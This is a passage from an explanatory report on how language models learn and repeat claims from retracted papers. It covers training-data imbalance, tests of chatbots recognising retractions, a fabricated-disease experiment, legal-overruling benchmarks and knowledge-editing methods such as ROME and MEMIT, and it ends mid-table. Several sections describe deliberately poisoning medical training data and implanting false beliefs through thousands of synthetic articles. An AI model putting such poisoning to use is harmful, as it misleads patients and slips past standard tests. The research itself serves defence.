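The calculation leaves out some warnings. Hsiao and Schneider excluded retraction notices, did not study news coverage, and looked for acknowledgements only after the calendar year of the retraction. The calculation therefore treats all 6,412 sentences from that year as having no warning, even if some did. Dropping those sentences, along with 31 whose retraction year is unknown, raises the share with warnings to 1.7%, or about 57 to one. If the 612 citing sentences excluded because they came from retraction notices were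 counted as warnings, the original share would rise to 2.7%, or about 36 to one.

The ratio is also an average over thousands of papers. It would be much less lopsided for Wakefield's paper on vaccines, since most later citations mentioned the retraction and newspapers covered the scandal for years. A sentence can cite a paper for its method without repeating its claim, so 66 to one is not the ratio of false statements to corrections.

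Articles like these are a major source of medical text for models. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, searched The Pile, a large public collection of training text, for medical terms. Most matches came from PubMed Central, the archive Hsiao and Schneider used, and from PubMed abstracts. Abstracts have no reference lists and seldom discuss other papers' retractions.

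### Do models discount unreliable sources?

The imbalance would matter less if models learned less from unreliable sources. Experiments show they can do so, but only when a label has helped them predict other text.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. They finetuned a model on definitions, which linked each alias to a famous person, and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. Every definition began with one of two meaningless six-character tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, and those with the second never did. If a definition with the first tag linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, for example, the answers described "xyz" as a queen.

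The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but without any questions. Tests showed that the model had learned more from the definitions with the reliable tag. Since the tags had no meaning of their own, the difference must have come from the first round of training.

The effect was small but statistically clear, and it disappeared when the tags no longer predicted which definitions were right. On one test, the model learned more from definitions with a new tag than from those with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this result, and they warned that they had used only toy data.

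*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic documents and found that a claim's source had almost no effect. The study finetuned a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on thousands of generated articles that all treated one false claim as true. The model adopted the claim about equally whether the articles attributed it to well-known people and institutions, to invented names, or to no one. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the result on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

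The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differed in what the model could learn from the source.

| | Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of reliability | Random tag at the start of each definition | Names of people and institutions in the article |
| Did the finetuning reward relying on it? | Yes, the tag predicted which definitions matched the answers | No, every article supported the same claim |
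| Text per claim | One short definition | Up to 40,000 articles |
| Effect of the source | Small but clear | Almost none |

If this explanation is right, a "retracted" label would teach a model to discount a paper only if other texts also treated the paper as unreliable. Most citing articles repeat the finding as if the paper had never been retracted, so the label would do little to help a model predict their text. Training would then do little to make the model use the label.

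Slocum and colleagues also tested explicit warnings. They began every article with a statement that it had been written to make models believe something false, and in another version they listed the false parts. These warnings weakened only the most absurd claims, such as a false law of gravity. They had little or no effect on more plausible claims, even though the model easily recognised the warning when asked whether such an article was trustworthy. This suggests that printing "RETRACTED" across a PDF may not be enough, although a few hundred real papers with that mark are a different case from thousands of articles pushing a single claim.

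Some developers already experiment with labels during pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text. The models learned faster, but mainly because the addresses grouped documents from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the test results of ordinary training on 100 billion. Labels that scored each document's educational quality brought no noticeable gain. Both studies measured how well the models learned in general, so they can't show whether labeling retracted papers would make a model rely on them less.

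Models are not good at judging a source even when the prompt names it. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at giving more weight to reliable sources. A source's popularity influenced them slightly more than its reliability, though both effects were tiny. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible information was enough to reverse that preference. These experiments tested how models use a prompt, which differs from how they learn in training, but repeated claims had a similar advantage in both.

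### How much text does it take?

A few million tokens can be enough to implant a false claim. Slocum and colleagues finetuned models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. The models usually began to answer as if the claim were true between 2,000 and 10,000 articles, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge needed more. These amounts are tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of tokens or more that developers use to train large models.

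Most retracted papers get far less attention. Hsiao and Schneider counted 48,134 sentences citing 7,813 retracted papers, which is about six sentences, or a few hundred tokens, per paper. This count covers only one archive and excludes the papers themselves and everything written about them elsewhere. But it suggests that models retain little of many obscure retracted findings, and that they are most likely to retain claims that many people repeated.

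The range of 1 to 5 million tokens is not a safety threshold for pretraining, because Slocum and colleagues were changing a finished model, and most of their claims contradicted something it had already learned. A model may need less text to learn a claim if it has seen nothing that contradicts it. It may need more if the relevant sentences are scattered through years' worth of unrelated text, because what it learns from each one has longer to fade before the next.

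Alber and colleagues deliberately added medical misinformation to a model's training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the experiment, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the data. The model's scores on standard language tests didn't change, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the increase.

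A tiny share of a large collection can still be a lot of text. For example, 0.001% of 500 billion tokens is 5 million tokens, which is at the top of the range that Slocum and colleagues found. The attack also differs from what happens with retracted papers, because an attacker can write text that never includes a correction, while genuine scientific literature contains at least some criticism and contrary evidence. The result shows that small amounts of medical misinformation can do harm, but it doesn't measure how much harm retracted papers do.

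Alber and colleagues also built a check that compared the model's answers with a database of established relationships between medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of the unsafe answers, and about four in five of its warnings were correct. A check like this screens what the model writes but doesn't change the training data. It also depends on the database, which could contain a relationship taken from a retracted trial.

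### Can developers filter the claim out?

A developer can easily remove retracted papers by matching their identifiers against the Retraction Watch list, but retraction databases disagree so much that one list would miss some papers. Even a complete list would leave the soy-label claim in the unmarked 2001 article. It would also leave claims in systematic reviews, news reports and articles that repeat a finding without citing its source.

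To remove those as well, a developer would need to filter by content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers on the subject, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and stayed in the data without further checks. In one version of the filter, the researchers deleted all the rest, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless, so the filter removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents.

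The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The resulting models, each with 6.9 billion weights, did much worse on tests of the filtered topic but as well as before on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens about the topic. This was far harder than with models whose safeguards had been added after training.

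That is strong evidence that developers can keep a topic out of a model. A single false claim is harder to keep out, partly because of vocabulary. Dangerous virology has its own technical terms, but an article claiming that codeine in breast milk poisons babies uses almost the same words as an article explaining why it doesn't. A keyword filter would remove both the claim and the correction. A classifier would have to determine whether each passage supports the claim, rejects it or only mentions it.

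Wrongly removing documents also does more harm when the target is a single claim. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, which is reasonable when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a whole topic. Someone filtering out one claim about codeine still wants the model to know about codeine. If 1,000 documents in a collection of 100 million repeat the claim, a filter that catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other documents would remove 950 that repeat the claim and about 100,000 that don't.

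A developer could accept wrongly removing 0.1% of sound documents to filter out one claim, but PubMed alone listed 7,813 retracted papers in 2020. If a developer ran 1,000 such filters and their mistakes fell at random, only about 37% of the sound documents would be left (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Checking for keywords first would considerably reduce the number of mistakes, but the remaining mistakes would remove articles on the same subject as the claim, which are the most likely to contain the better evidence.

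A filter for a single claim also has less room for error than a filter for a whole topic. A topic consists of many facts, so a few missed documents won't teach a model much of it. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that a few thousand articles can be enough to teach a model one claim. A filter that misses a small percentage of a popular claim's restatements might therefore achieve very little.

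Even a perfect filter wouldn't protect a model from a false claim in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' models could still use the dangerous information when it appeared there. A filter that removed the claim about codeine would probably remove the objections too, so the model couldn't draw on them if a user pasted in the *Lancet* report. It may be better to leave a well-known false claim in the training data and add many clear explanations of why it is wrong. Filtering makes more sense for paper-mill articles and fabricated data, which contain little useful information.

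Developers can filter out only papers that journals have already retracted, so any model trained on the codeine report before *The Lancet* withdrew it would have learned from it as a sound source.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

Tracing tools could help developers find the documents that a filter missed. The simplest kind searches the training data for word sequences that also appear in the model's answer. This works well for copied sentences but can miss paraphrases, which is how most authors repeat a finding. *LMEnt* finds passages that mention the same person, place or thing as the question. That would find many of the texts about codeine and breastfeeding, but someone would still have to read them to see which supported the claim.

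Neither method shows that a passage caused the answer. Influence functions are meant to estimate how much a given training document changed the probability of a particular output. Berglund and colleagues describe an early use of the method in which researchers found signs of the reversal curse in pretraining as well as finetuning. But when hundreds of documents state the same claim, each may have contributed only a little, and deleting the most influential one would barely change the answer.

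Outsiders can rarely use these tools on commercial chatbots, because most companies keep their training data secret. With an open model such as OLMo, a researcher can search the training data but may find only a review article that hasn't been retracted. The researcher would then have to check the review's references by hand to find the withdrawn trial it relied on.

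## Do current models repeat retracted claims or say that they were retracted?

Chatbots often present retracted papers as sound research. When a researcher asked models without web search about well-known retracted papers, they recognised fewer than one in five as retracted. Tools that can search do better, but in a comparison of nine, even the best handled only 8 of 15 papers correctly throughout. Nearly all these tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have since replaced most of them and may do better, although ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake in October 2026.

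### Recognising a retracted paper from memory

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models whether each of 161 papers had been retracted. All three were open-weight models, which can be run offline, so they could draw only on what they had learned in training. Journals had retracted all the papers before October 2023, at least nine months before any of the models' knowledge cutoffs. The papers had received unusually heavy coverage in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, which made the test easier than one using obscure papers would have been.

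Each prompt gave a paper's title and abstract, explained what a retraction is and asked for a yes or no.

| Model | Retracted papers recognised | Share of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B (DeepSeek) | 19 | 12% |

All three models identified the same 14 papers as retracted, whereas independent guesses at these rates would be expected to agree on fewer than one. The models had evidently learned about some retractions in training. But all three missed the same 125 papers, perhaps because a model can learn about a retraction without connecting it to the paper's title and abstract.

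Even when a model correctly identified a paper as retracted, it usually gave a reason that was partly or completely wrong. One of the papers reported a material that conducted electricity without resistance near room temperature. Gemma 3 attributed its retraction to data fabrication and doubts about whether the data could be reproduced. According to the retraction notice, the paper did not accurately describe the materials, the measurements or the data processing.

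The models rarely identified a retraction unless the text was labelled as retracted. When they answered no, they often explained that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, and Thelwall suspected that they had only scanned the text they were given. Three papers in a comparison group turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and when the models received the full text of these papers, they answered correctly eight times out of nine.

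The models also could not work out which papers deserved retraction. When Thelwall asked them whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in each of eight journals, and GPT OSS for between 58% and 95%. Thelwall checked some of the reported errors by hand and found that some were real but trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and others did not exist.

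### What is a "retracted" verdict worth?

About a third of these models' "retracted" verdicts would be right if someone used them to screen ordinary papers. The calculation needs three numbers:

- *h*, the share of retracted papers that the model flags
- *f*, the share of unretracted papers that it wrongly flags
- *r*, the share of all papers that journals have retracted

The share of "retracted" verdicts that are right is then

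h × r / (h × r + f × (1 − r))

Pooling the three models gives 73 hits in 483 answers, so *h* is 15.1%. For *f*, Thelwall asked about a benchmark of 34,070 unretracted articles from the open-access publisher MDPI. Using only titles and abstracts, the models gave 28 false alarms and 48,803 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 0.057%. Suppose that journals have retracted 2 papers in every 1,000. Among a million papers, the models would answer as follows:

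| Model's answer | Retracted papers | Unretracted papers |
|---|---|---|
| "Retracted" | 302 | 572 |
| "Not retracted" | 1,698 | 997,428 |

Only 302 of the 874 "retracted" verdicts (35%) would be right, because unretracted papers are so much more common that even a tiny false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits.

A model's "not retracted" verdict gives a reader almost no information, since it lowers the estimated chance that the paper was retracted only from 0.20% to 0.17%.

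The result depends a lot on which papers people ask about. If one in ten had been retracted, as might happen in a batch that already looked suspicious, 97% of the "retracted" verdicts would be right. The models would probably recognise fewer retractions among obscure papers. If they recognised only 5%, just 15% of the "retracted" verdicts would be right in ordinary screening. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based only on usable answers about one publisher's articles.

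Other chatbots have wrongly flagged far more papers as retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test by Konradin Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. These were 50 retracted and 50 unretracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else on Retraction Watch's list, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of the papers by the other J. Boldts.

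The difference suggests that the chatbots were partly judging papers by their author. An author's many retractions are a good reason to look more closely at a paper, but they don't establish that a journal has withdrawn it. Even if the chatbots caught 50% of retracted papers, a false-alarm rate of 4.5% would mean that only about 2% of their "retracted" verdicts on papers in general were right. The true share is probably higher, because the innocent authors had the same name as Boldt and appeared in the same list, which may have made false alarms more likely.

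Metze's team began testing in April and retested seven of the chatbots in July. Some of the July answers were vaguer, for example describing a paper as "worth double-checking". Metze considered such hedging useless in practice. It could still help a reader who then looked the paper up, but checking every reference in a retraction database is safer.

### Warnings nobody asked for

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested whether GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, would mention a paper's retraction without being asked, and it never did. In September 2024, they asked the model, which had no web access, to judge the quality of 217 papers. Most had been retracted, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or serious public criticism. The model rated each paper 30 times from its title and abstract,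 on the star scale that the British government uses to assess university research.

None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average rating was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

The knowledge cutoff explains very little of this, because only eight of the 217 papers drew their first serious criticism after GPT-4o mini's cutoff in October 2023. The prompt may explain more, because it was about research quality rather than whether the paper was still considered valid. But a good referee would not call a paper world-leading without mentioning that the journal had retracted it.

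For two further papers, the researchers accidentally gave GPT-4o mini the retraction notice instead of the abstract. These papers averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, close to the bottom of the scale. The model could therefore take a retraction into account when the notice was in the prompt, even though it never mentioned one from memory.

### Does the model still rely on the claim?

Thelwall and colleagues also tested the claims without naming the papers. They took 61 main findings from the retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true. They left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, so the soy-label claim would not have qualified.

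| GPT-4o mini's answer about the claim | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---|
| True or generally true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true | 13.0% |
| Debated or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established or not supported | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. Some of the claims may be true, so this share is not an error rate. The test also had no comparison group of claims from sound papers, so it can't show whether retraction made positive answers less likely.

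At least one positive answer was wrong. GPT-4o mini endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* was the earliest known species of cheetah. The species was based on a single fossil that proved to be a forgery, and the paper describing it was retracted in 2012.

The model's answers also varied when the researchers repeated a question. For five of the claims, the model said at least once that the claim was true and at least once that it was unproven or untrue.

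The model's answers expressed doubt about another five claims all ten times. Three of these were about Covid-19 and either ivermectin, face masks or vaccination, which suggests that the model had either learned from extensive public criticism or received special safety training on these subjects. Similarly, authors who cite retracted papers mention the retraction much more often after a public scandal.

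### Chatbots and research tools with access to papers

Search should help, because a tool can find the journal's retraction notice even if the model never learned about it. For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested six general chatbots and three products for finding research, all free, between June and September 2025. Some could search the web or databases of papers, but the researchers did not separate answers that used a search from answers that didn't.

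They chose 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five of the most recent. For each paper they asked every tool to

1. give an overview of publications on the topic
2. list relevant articles
3. summarise the paper
4. say whether it had been retracted
5. explain why.

The researchers asked every question twice. A tool succeeded on a paper only if it answered all five questions correctly. Mentioning the paper without saying it had been retracted counted as a mistake, and so did calling it "controversial" or "heavily criticized".

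| Tool | Papers handled fully correctly, of 15 | Papers appearing without a warning in overviews or lists | Repeated answers whose score changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 16.0% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 16.0% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 22.7% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 10.7% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9.3% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 10.7% |
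| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25.3% |

The ranking of the general chatbots means little because each was tested on only 15 papers. Eight successes out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 75%. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between the chatbots, which succeeded in 36 of 90 attempts, and the research products (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus), which succeeded in none of 45.

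The figures on overviews need more caution, because a tool could avoid a mistake by failing to find the retracted paper. A tool that searched the literature thoroughly had more chances to include a retracted paper than one that listed a few familiar articles. The researchers later tested unretracted papers for comparison, and the tools retrieved the expected article in up to 90% of cases, but this test used newer versions of the tools.

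The strict scoring also gives no credit for partial successes. A chatbot that correctly reported a retraction but gave the wrong reason failed on that paper, as did one that missed the retraction. One of the 15 papers was a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted and republished with a corrected analysis in 2018. A summary based on the new version could be scientifically sound and still fail for leaving out the retraction.

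MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) found similar problems in research tools. It built on a study in which a team led by Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) about 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. ChatGPT cited retracted papers in five answers and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues cite the same study for a failure rate above 70%, which does not match those counts.

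In June 2025, the magazine put questions based on the same 21 papers to four research tools. None of them mentioned a retraction.

| Tool | Retracted papers cited, of 21 |
|---|---|
| Elicit | 5 |
| Perplexity | 11 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 |
| Consensus | 18 |

Consensus then added retraction data from several sources. When the magazine repeated the test in August, the tool cited only five of the papers. This was a large improvement in two months, and it didn't require a better model. However, Labenbacher's team found no fully correct set of answers from the July version of Consensus.

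Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) found the highest rate of retraction warnings, in *AI misuse of retracted literature*. They tested GPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in 2025 on 93 retracted stem-cell papers. Their questions quoted a paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it, so naming the retracted paper was correct as long as the chatbot also mentioned the retraction.

| Model | Used a retracted paper | Mentioned the retraction | Invented a reference |
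|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

These figures come from the study's results table. The text gives different figures for two of the counts, including 53 instead of 69 for Grok 3. By the table's figures, GPT-4o mentioned the retraction in about 62% of the answers that used a retracted paper, and Grok 3 did in 46%. DeepSeek-V3 looks safest in the first column only because it made up references instead of finding real ones. None of the models described any of 20 unretracted papers as retracted.

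This test was fairly easy for any chatbot that searched the web, because Yao and colleagues had found the papers by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction". The study did not control whether the chatbots searched, but GPT-4o supplied links to articles in part of the test. These labels may explain why GPT-4o gave so many more warnings than GPT-4o mini had given from memory. Even so, GPT-4o left out the retraction in more than a third of the answers that used a retracted paper.

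In the most recent test, in October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT only two questions. The first was about soy labels and taste, and ChatGPT described Wansink's retracted paper as peer-reviewed and the most directly relevant study. They also asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a protein found on immune cells, regulates the immune response. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper from the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* as the "one authoritative citation" to use. The journal had retracted that paper in July 2024 because of falsified data.

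The TIGIT answer is the more serious mistake, because that retraction concerned the evidence rather than copied text. McIntosh and Agrawal did not identify the version of ChatGPT or report how many other questions they had tried, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from the examples. The examples do show that the problem still existed in late 2026, more than nine years after the soy-label retraction.

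### A disease that never existed

Chatbots have also repeated claims that were invented from the start. In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made up an eye condition called bixonimania. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review). According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it a "relatively rare condition" by April. Google's Gemini said blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it.

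The team had left obvious clues. The lead author's name meant "lying loser", the funders included the Galactic Triad, and one preprint stated that the entire paper was made up. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained that chatbots given the symptoms first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the fake disease, after the user had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

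Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show how web pages end up in training data, but the early answers more likely came from search. They appeared within months of the posts. Four short texts are also very little to train on, and Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of articles to implant a false claim. A chatbot that searched for the unfamiliar word would have found little except the team's posts.

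A peer-reviewed article later cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to treat it as real. The preprint server has since removed both preprints.

The experiment shows that the chatbots could accept a source whose own text said it was fake. It does not measure how models handle retractions, because no journal had withdrawn anything when the chatbots gave these answers. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarises a much larger 2026 test with similar results, in which Omar and colleagues put 3.4 million prompts to 20 models. They found that the models' safety filters could not reliably tell fabricated medical claims from true ones if the claims used familiar clinical language.

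### Overruled cases and corrected laws

Early tests of legal knowledge asked models when a court had overruled a case. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes one from 2024, which gave models the case's name and citation and asked for the year. The task was part of a wider set of legal questions, on which GPT-4 did best overall, followed by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Developers have long since replaced all four models, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest.

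Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested newer models on reading instead of recall. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. Each prompt included the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words. They asked which case or cases that decision had overruled, then whether it had overruled the earlier case in the pair. They also asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

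| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

In the first task, models got no credit for partial answers. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two earlier cases, so a model that named only one was marked wrong. Some models also picked a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule, or one that did not appear in it. Finding a name in a supplied text should be easy, so a technical fault may have contributed to the scores near zero.

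GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in different ways on the second task. GPT-5 wrongly denied 55 of the overrulings and answered "unknown" three times. Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times, but when it gave a definite answer, it was right in 100 of 105 cases. Gemini's mistakes would be safer for a lawyer, because "unknown" is a reason to check, whereas a false denial could lead the lawyer to rely on an overruled precedent.

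The perfect scores on the reverse question are less impressive than they look, because the correct answer was always "false" and a model could work it out from the dates alone. A better control would have used cases that the opinion discussed but did not overrule. Without one, nobody can calculate how often a model is right when it says a case was overruled. Thelwall's false alarms make that calculation possible for retractions.

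Older opinions were harder for every model. GPT-5 identified the overruled cases in 82.5% of the pairs decided since 1954, but in only 35.3% of those from before 1882. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar language and citation styles, and to training data dominated by modern law. The early group had only 17 pairs, so the exact figure for it is unreliable.

The most recent legal results, from October 2026, concern errors in legislation. The European Union sometimes publishes a law with a mistake and later issues an official correction, called a corrigendum. Gracia wrote 59 questions whose answers depended on these corrections and put them to five open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and Mistral Medium 3.5, without giving the models any documents.

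In 57% of the 295 answers, the models gave neither the original nor the corrected version. When they gave one of the two, it was the original 45% of the time, about as often as random choice would produce. Only one answer was that the model did not know. In one case, all five models described a safety test for plastics in contact with food as optional, as in the original text, although the corrected law makes it mandatory. Larger models were not noticeably better.

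Those answers don't prove that the models had learned the uncorrected text, because Gracia did not ask similar questions about laws that had never needed correcting. Most of the wrong answers were also about the scope of a rule, where it is more debatable whether a correction changes anything important.

Gracia then showed the same models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected text 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When Gracia labelled one passage as the original and the other as the corrigendum, with dates, those four chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, chose correctly only 65% of the time. The labels made the task easy because they identified the correction, but without them the models had done little better than chance.

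## Can knowledge editing replace a false claim in a model?

Engineers can edit a model to change its answer to a question about one fact. But the new answer often doesn't carry over to related questions, and most editing methods damage the model after enough edits. Finetuning on thousands of generated articles changes a model more thoroughly. Both approaches require a new claim to replace the old one, which a retraction usually doesn't provide.

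### A layer as a store of facts

Knowledge editing means changing a trained model so that it states a chosen fact differently while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that much later research builds on.

A language model is a stack of layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to the numbers in each list. Meng and colleagues wanted to find out which layers supply a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on a sentence about a subject, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. Then they kept the noise but restored one of the lists to its value from the first run, to see how much more likely the right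 answer became.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single list in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Much of this effect came from the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes each token separately.

ROME treats the last set of weights in one of these blocks as a store. The input is a key, a list of numbers that identifies the subject. The output is a value, a list that represents what the model associates with that subject. To edit a fact, ROME calculates the subject's key, searches for a value that makes the new answer very probable, and changes the weights so that the key retrieves that value:

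W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- *W* is the table of weights before the edit, and *W′* is the table afterwards.
- *k* is the subject's key, and *v* is the new value.
- *Wk* is the value that the key retrieves before the edit, so *v − Wk* is the change the edit has to make.
- *C* records how strongly keys from ordinary text (a sample of Wikipedia) use each direction, and *C⁻¹* is its inverse.
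- *Λ* is the required change, scaled so that the edited weights return exactly *v*.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

Multiplying one column by one row gives the simplest kind of table, which mathematicians call rank one.

For example, suppose a key has two numbers and a value has one. A positive value gives "Seattle" and a negative one gives "Paris". The weights are (3, 1) and the key for the Space Needle is (1, 1), so the value is 3 + 1 = 4, which gives "Seattle". The engineer wants a value of −1. Ordinary text uses the first number in the key more than the second, so *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

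- C⁻¹k = (1/4, 1/1) = (0.25, 1)
- Λ = (−1 − 4) / (0.25 + 1) = −4
- W′ = (3, 1) − 4 × (0.25, 1) = (2, −3)

The Space Needle's key now gives 2 − 3 = −1, which stands for "Paris". The table shows the results for two other Seattle landmarks with similar keys.

| Subject | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 |
| Landmark A | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| Landmark B | (0, 1) | 1 | −3 |

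Landmark A stays in Seattle because *C* kept most of the change away from the number that ordinary text uses most. Without *C*, landmark A's value would have fallen to 0.5. But the edit also unintentionally moved landmark B to Paris. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which makes such side effects easier to avoid, but they can still happen whenever two keys overlap.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they wrote for the purpose. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. The model still favoured the right answer for 75.4% of similar subjects, down slightly from 78.1% before the edit. They made each edit separately. They intended ROME for studying how models store facts, not for correcting models in use.

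### Editing thousands of facts

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, puts the keys of all the edited facts side by side in a table *K₁* and changes the weights by

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here *R* contains the differences between the wanted values and the current ones, and *C₀* is a scaled-up version of ROME's *C*, which represents everything already stored. ROME requires the new value to fit exactly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT instead minimizes the total squared error over old and new facts together, so it can fit one fact slightly worse to protect others. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers.

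In one test, Meng and colleagues edited 10,000 correct facts from zsRE, a question-answering collection, into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The share of questions about these facts that it answered correctly rose from 26.4% to 96.7%. When they instead used ROME to make the same edits one after another, the share fell from 26.4% to 21.0%.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to stop edits from disturbing other facts at all. They collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a table *K₀* and looked for directions that these keys hardly use. A projection table *P* then removes the part of an edit that lies in any other direction. That makes *ΔPK₀* zero, so

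(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and every key in the sample should retrieve the same value as before.

In the example above, landmark A's key uses only the first number, so protecting A means leaving the first weight unchanged and making the edit entirely through the second. If we ignore AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes, the new weights are (3, −4). These weights place the Space Needle in Paris and keep landmark A's value at 3, but the value of landmark B, which was not protected, drops to −4. Protecting B as well would freeze both weights and make the edit impossible. A real layer has many more directions, but their number is still limited.

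Fang and colleagues compared the methods after 2,000 edits from CounterFact to Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights:

| Method | New answer favoured | New answer favoured after rewording | Right answer still favoured for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
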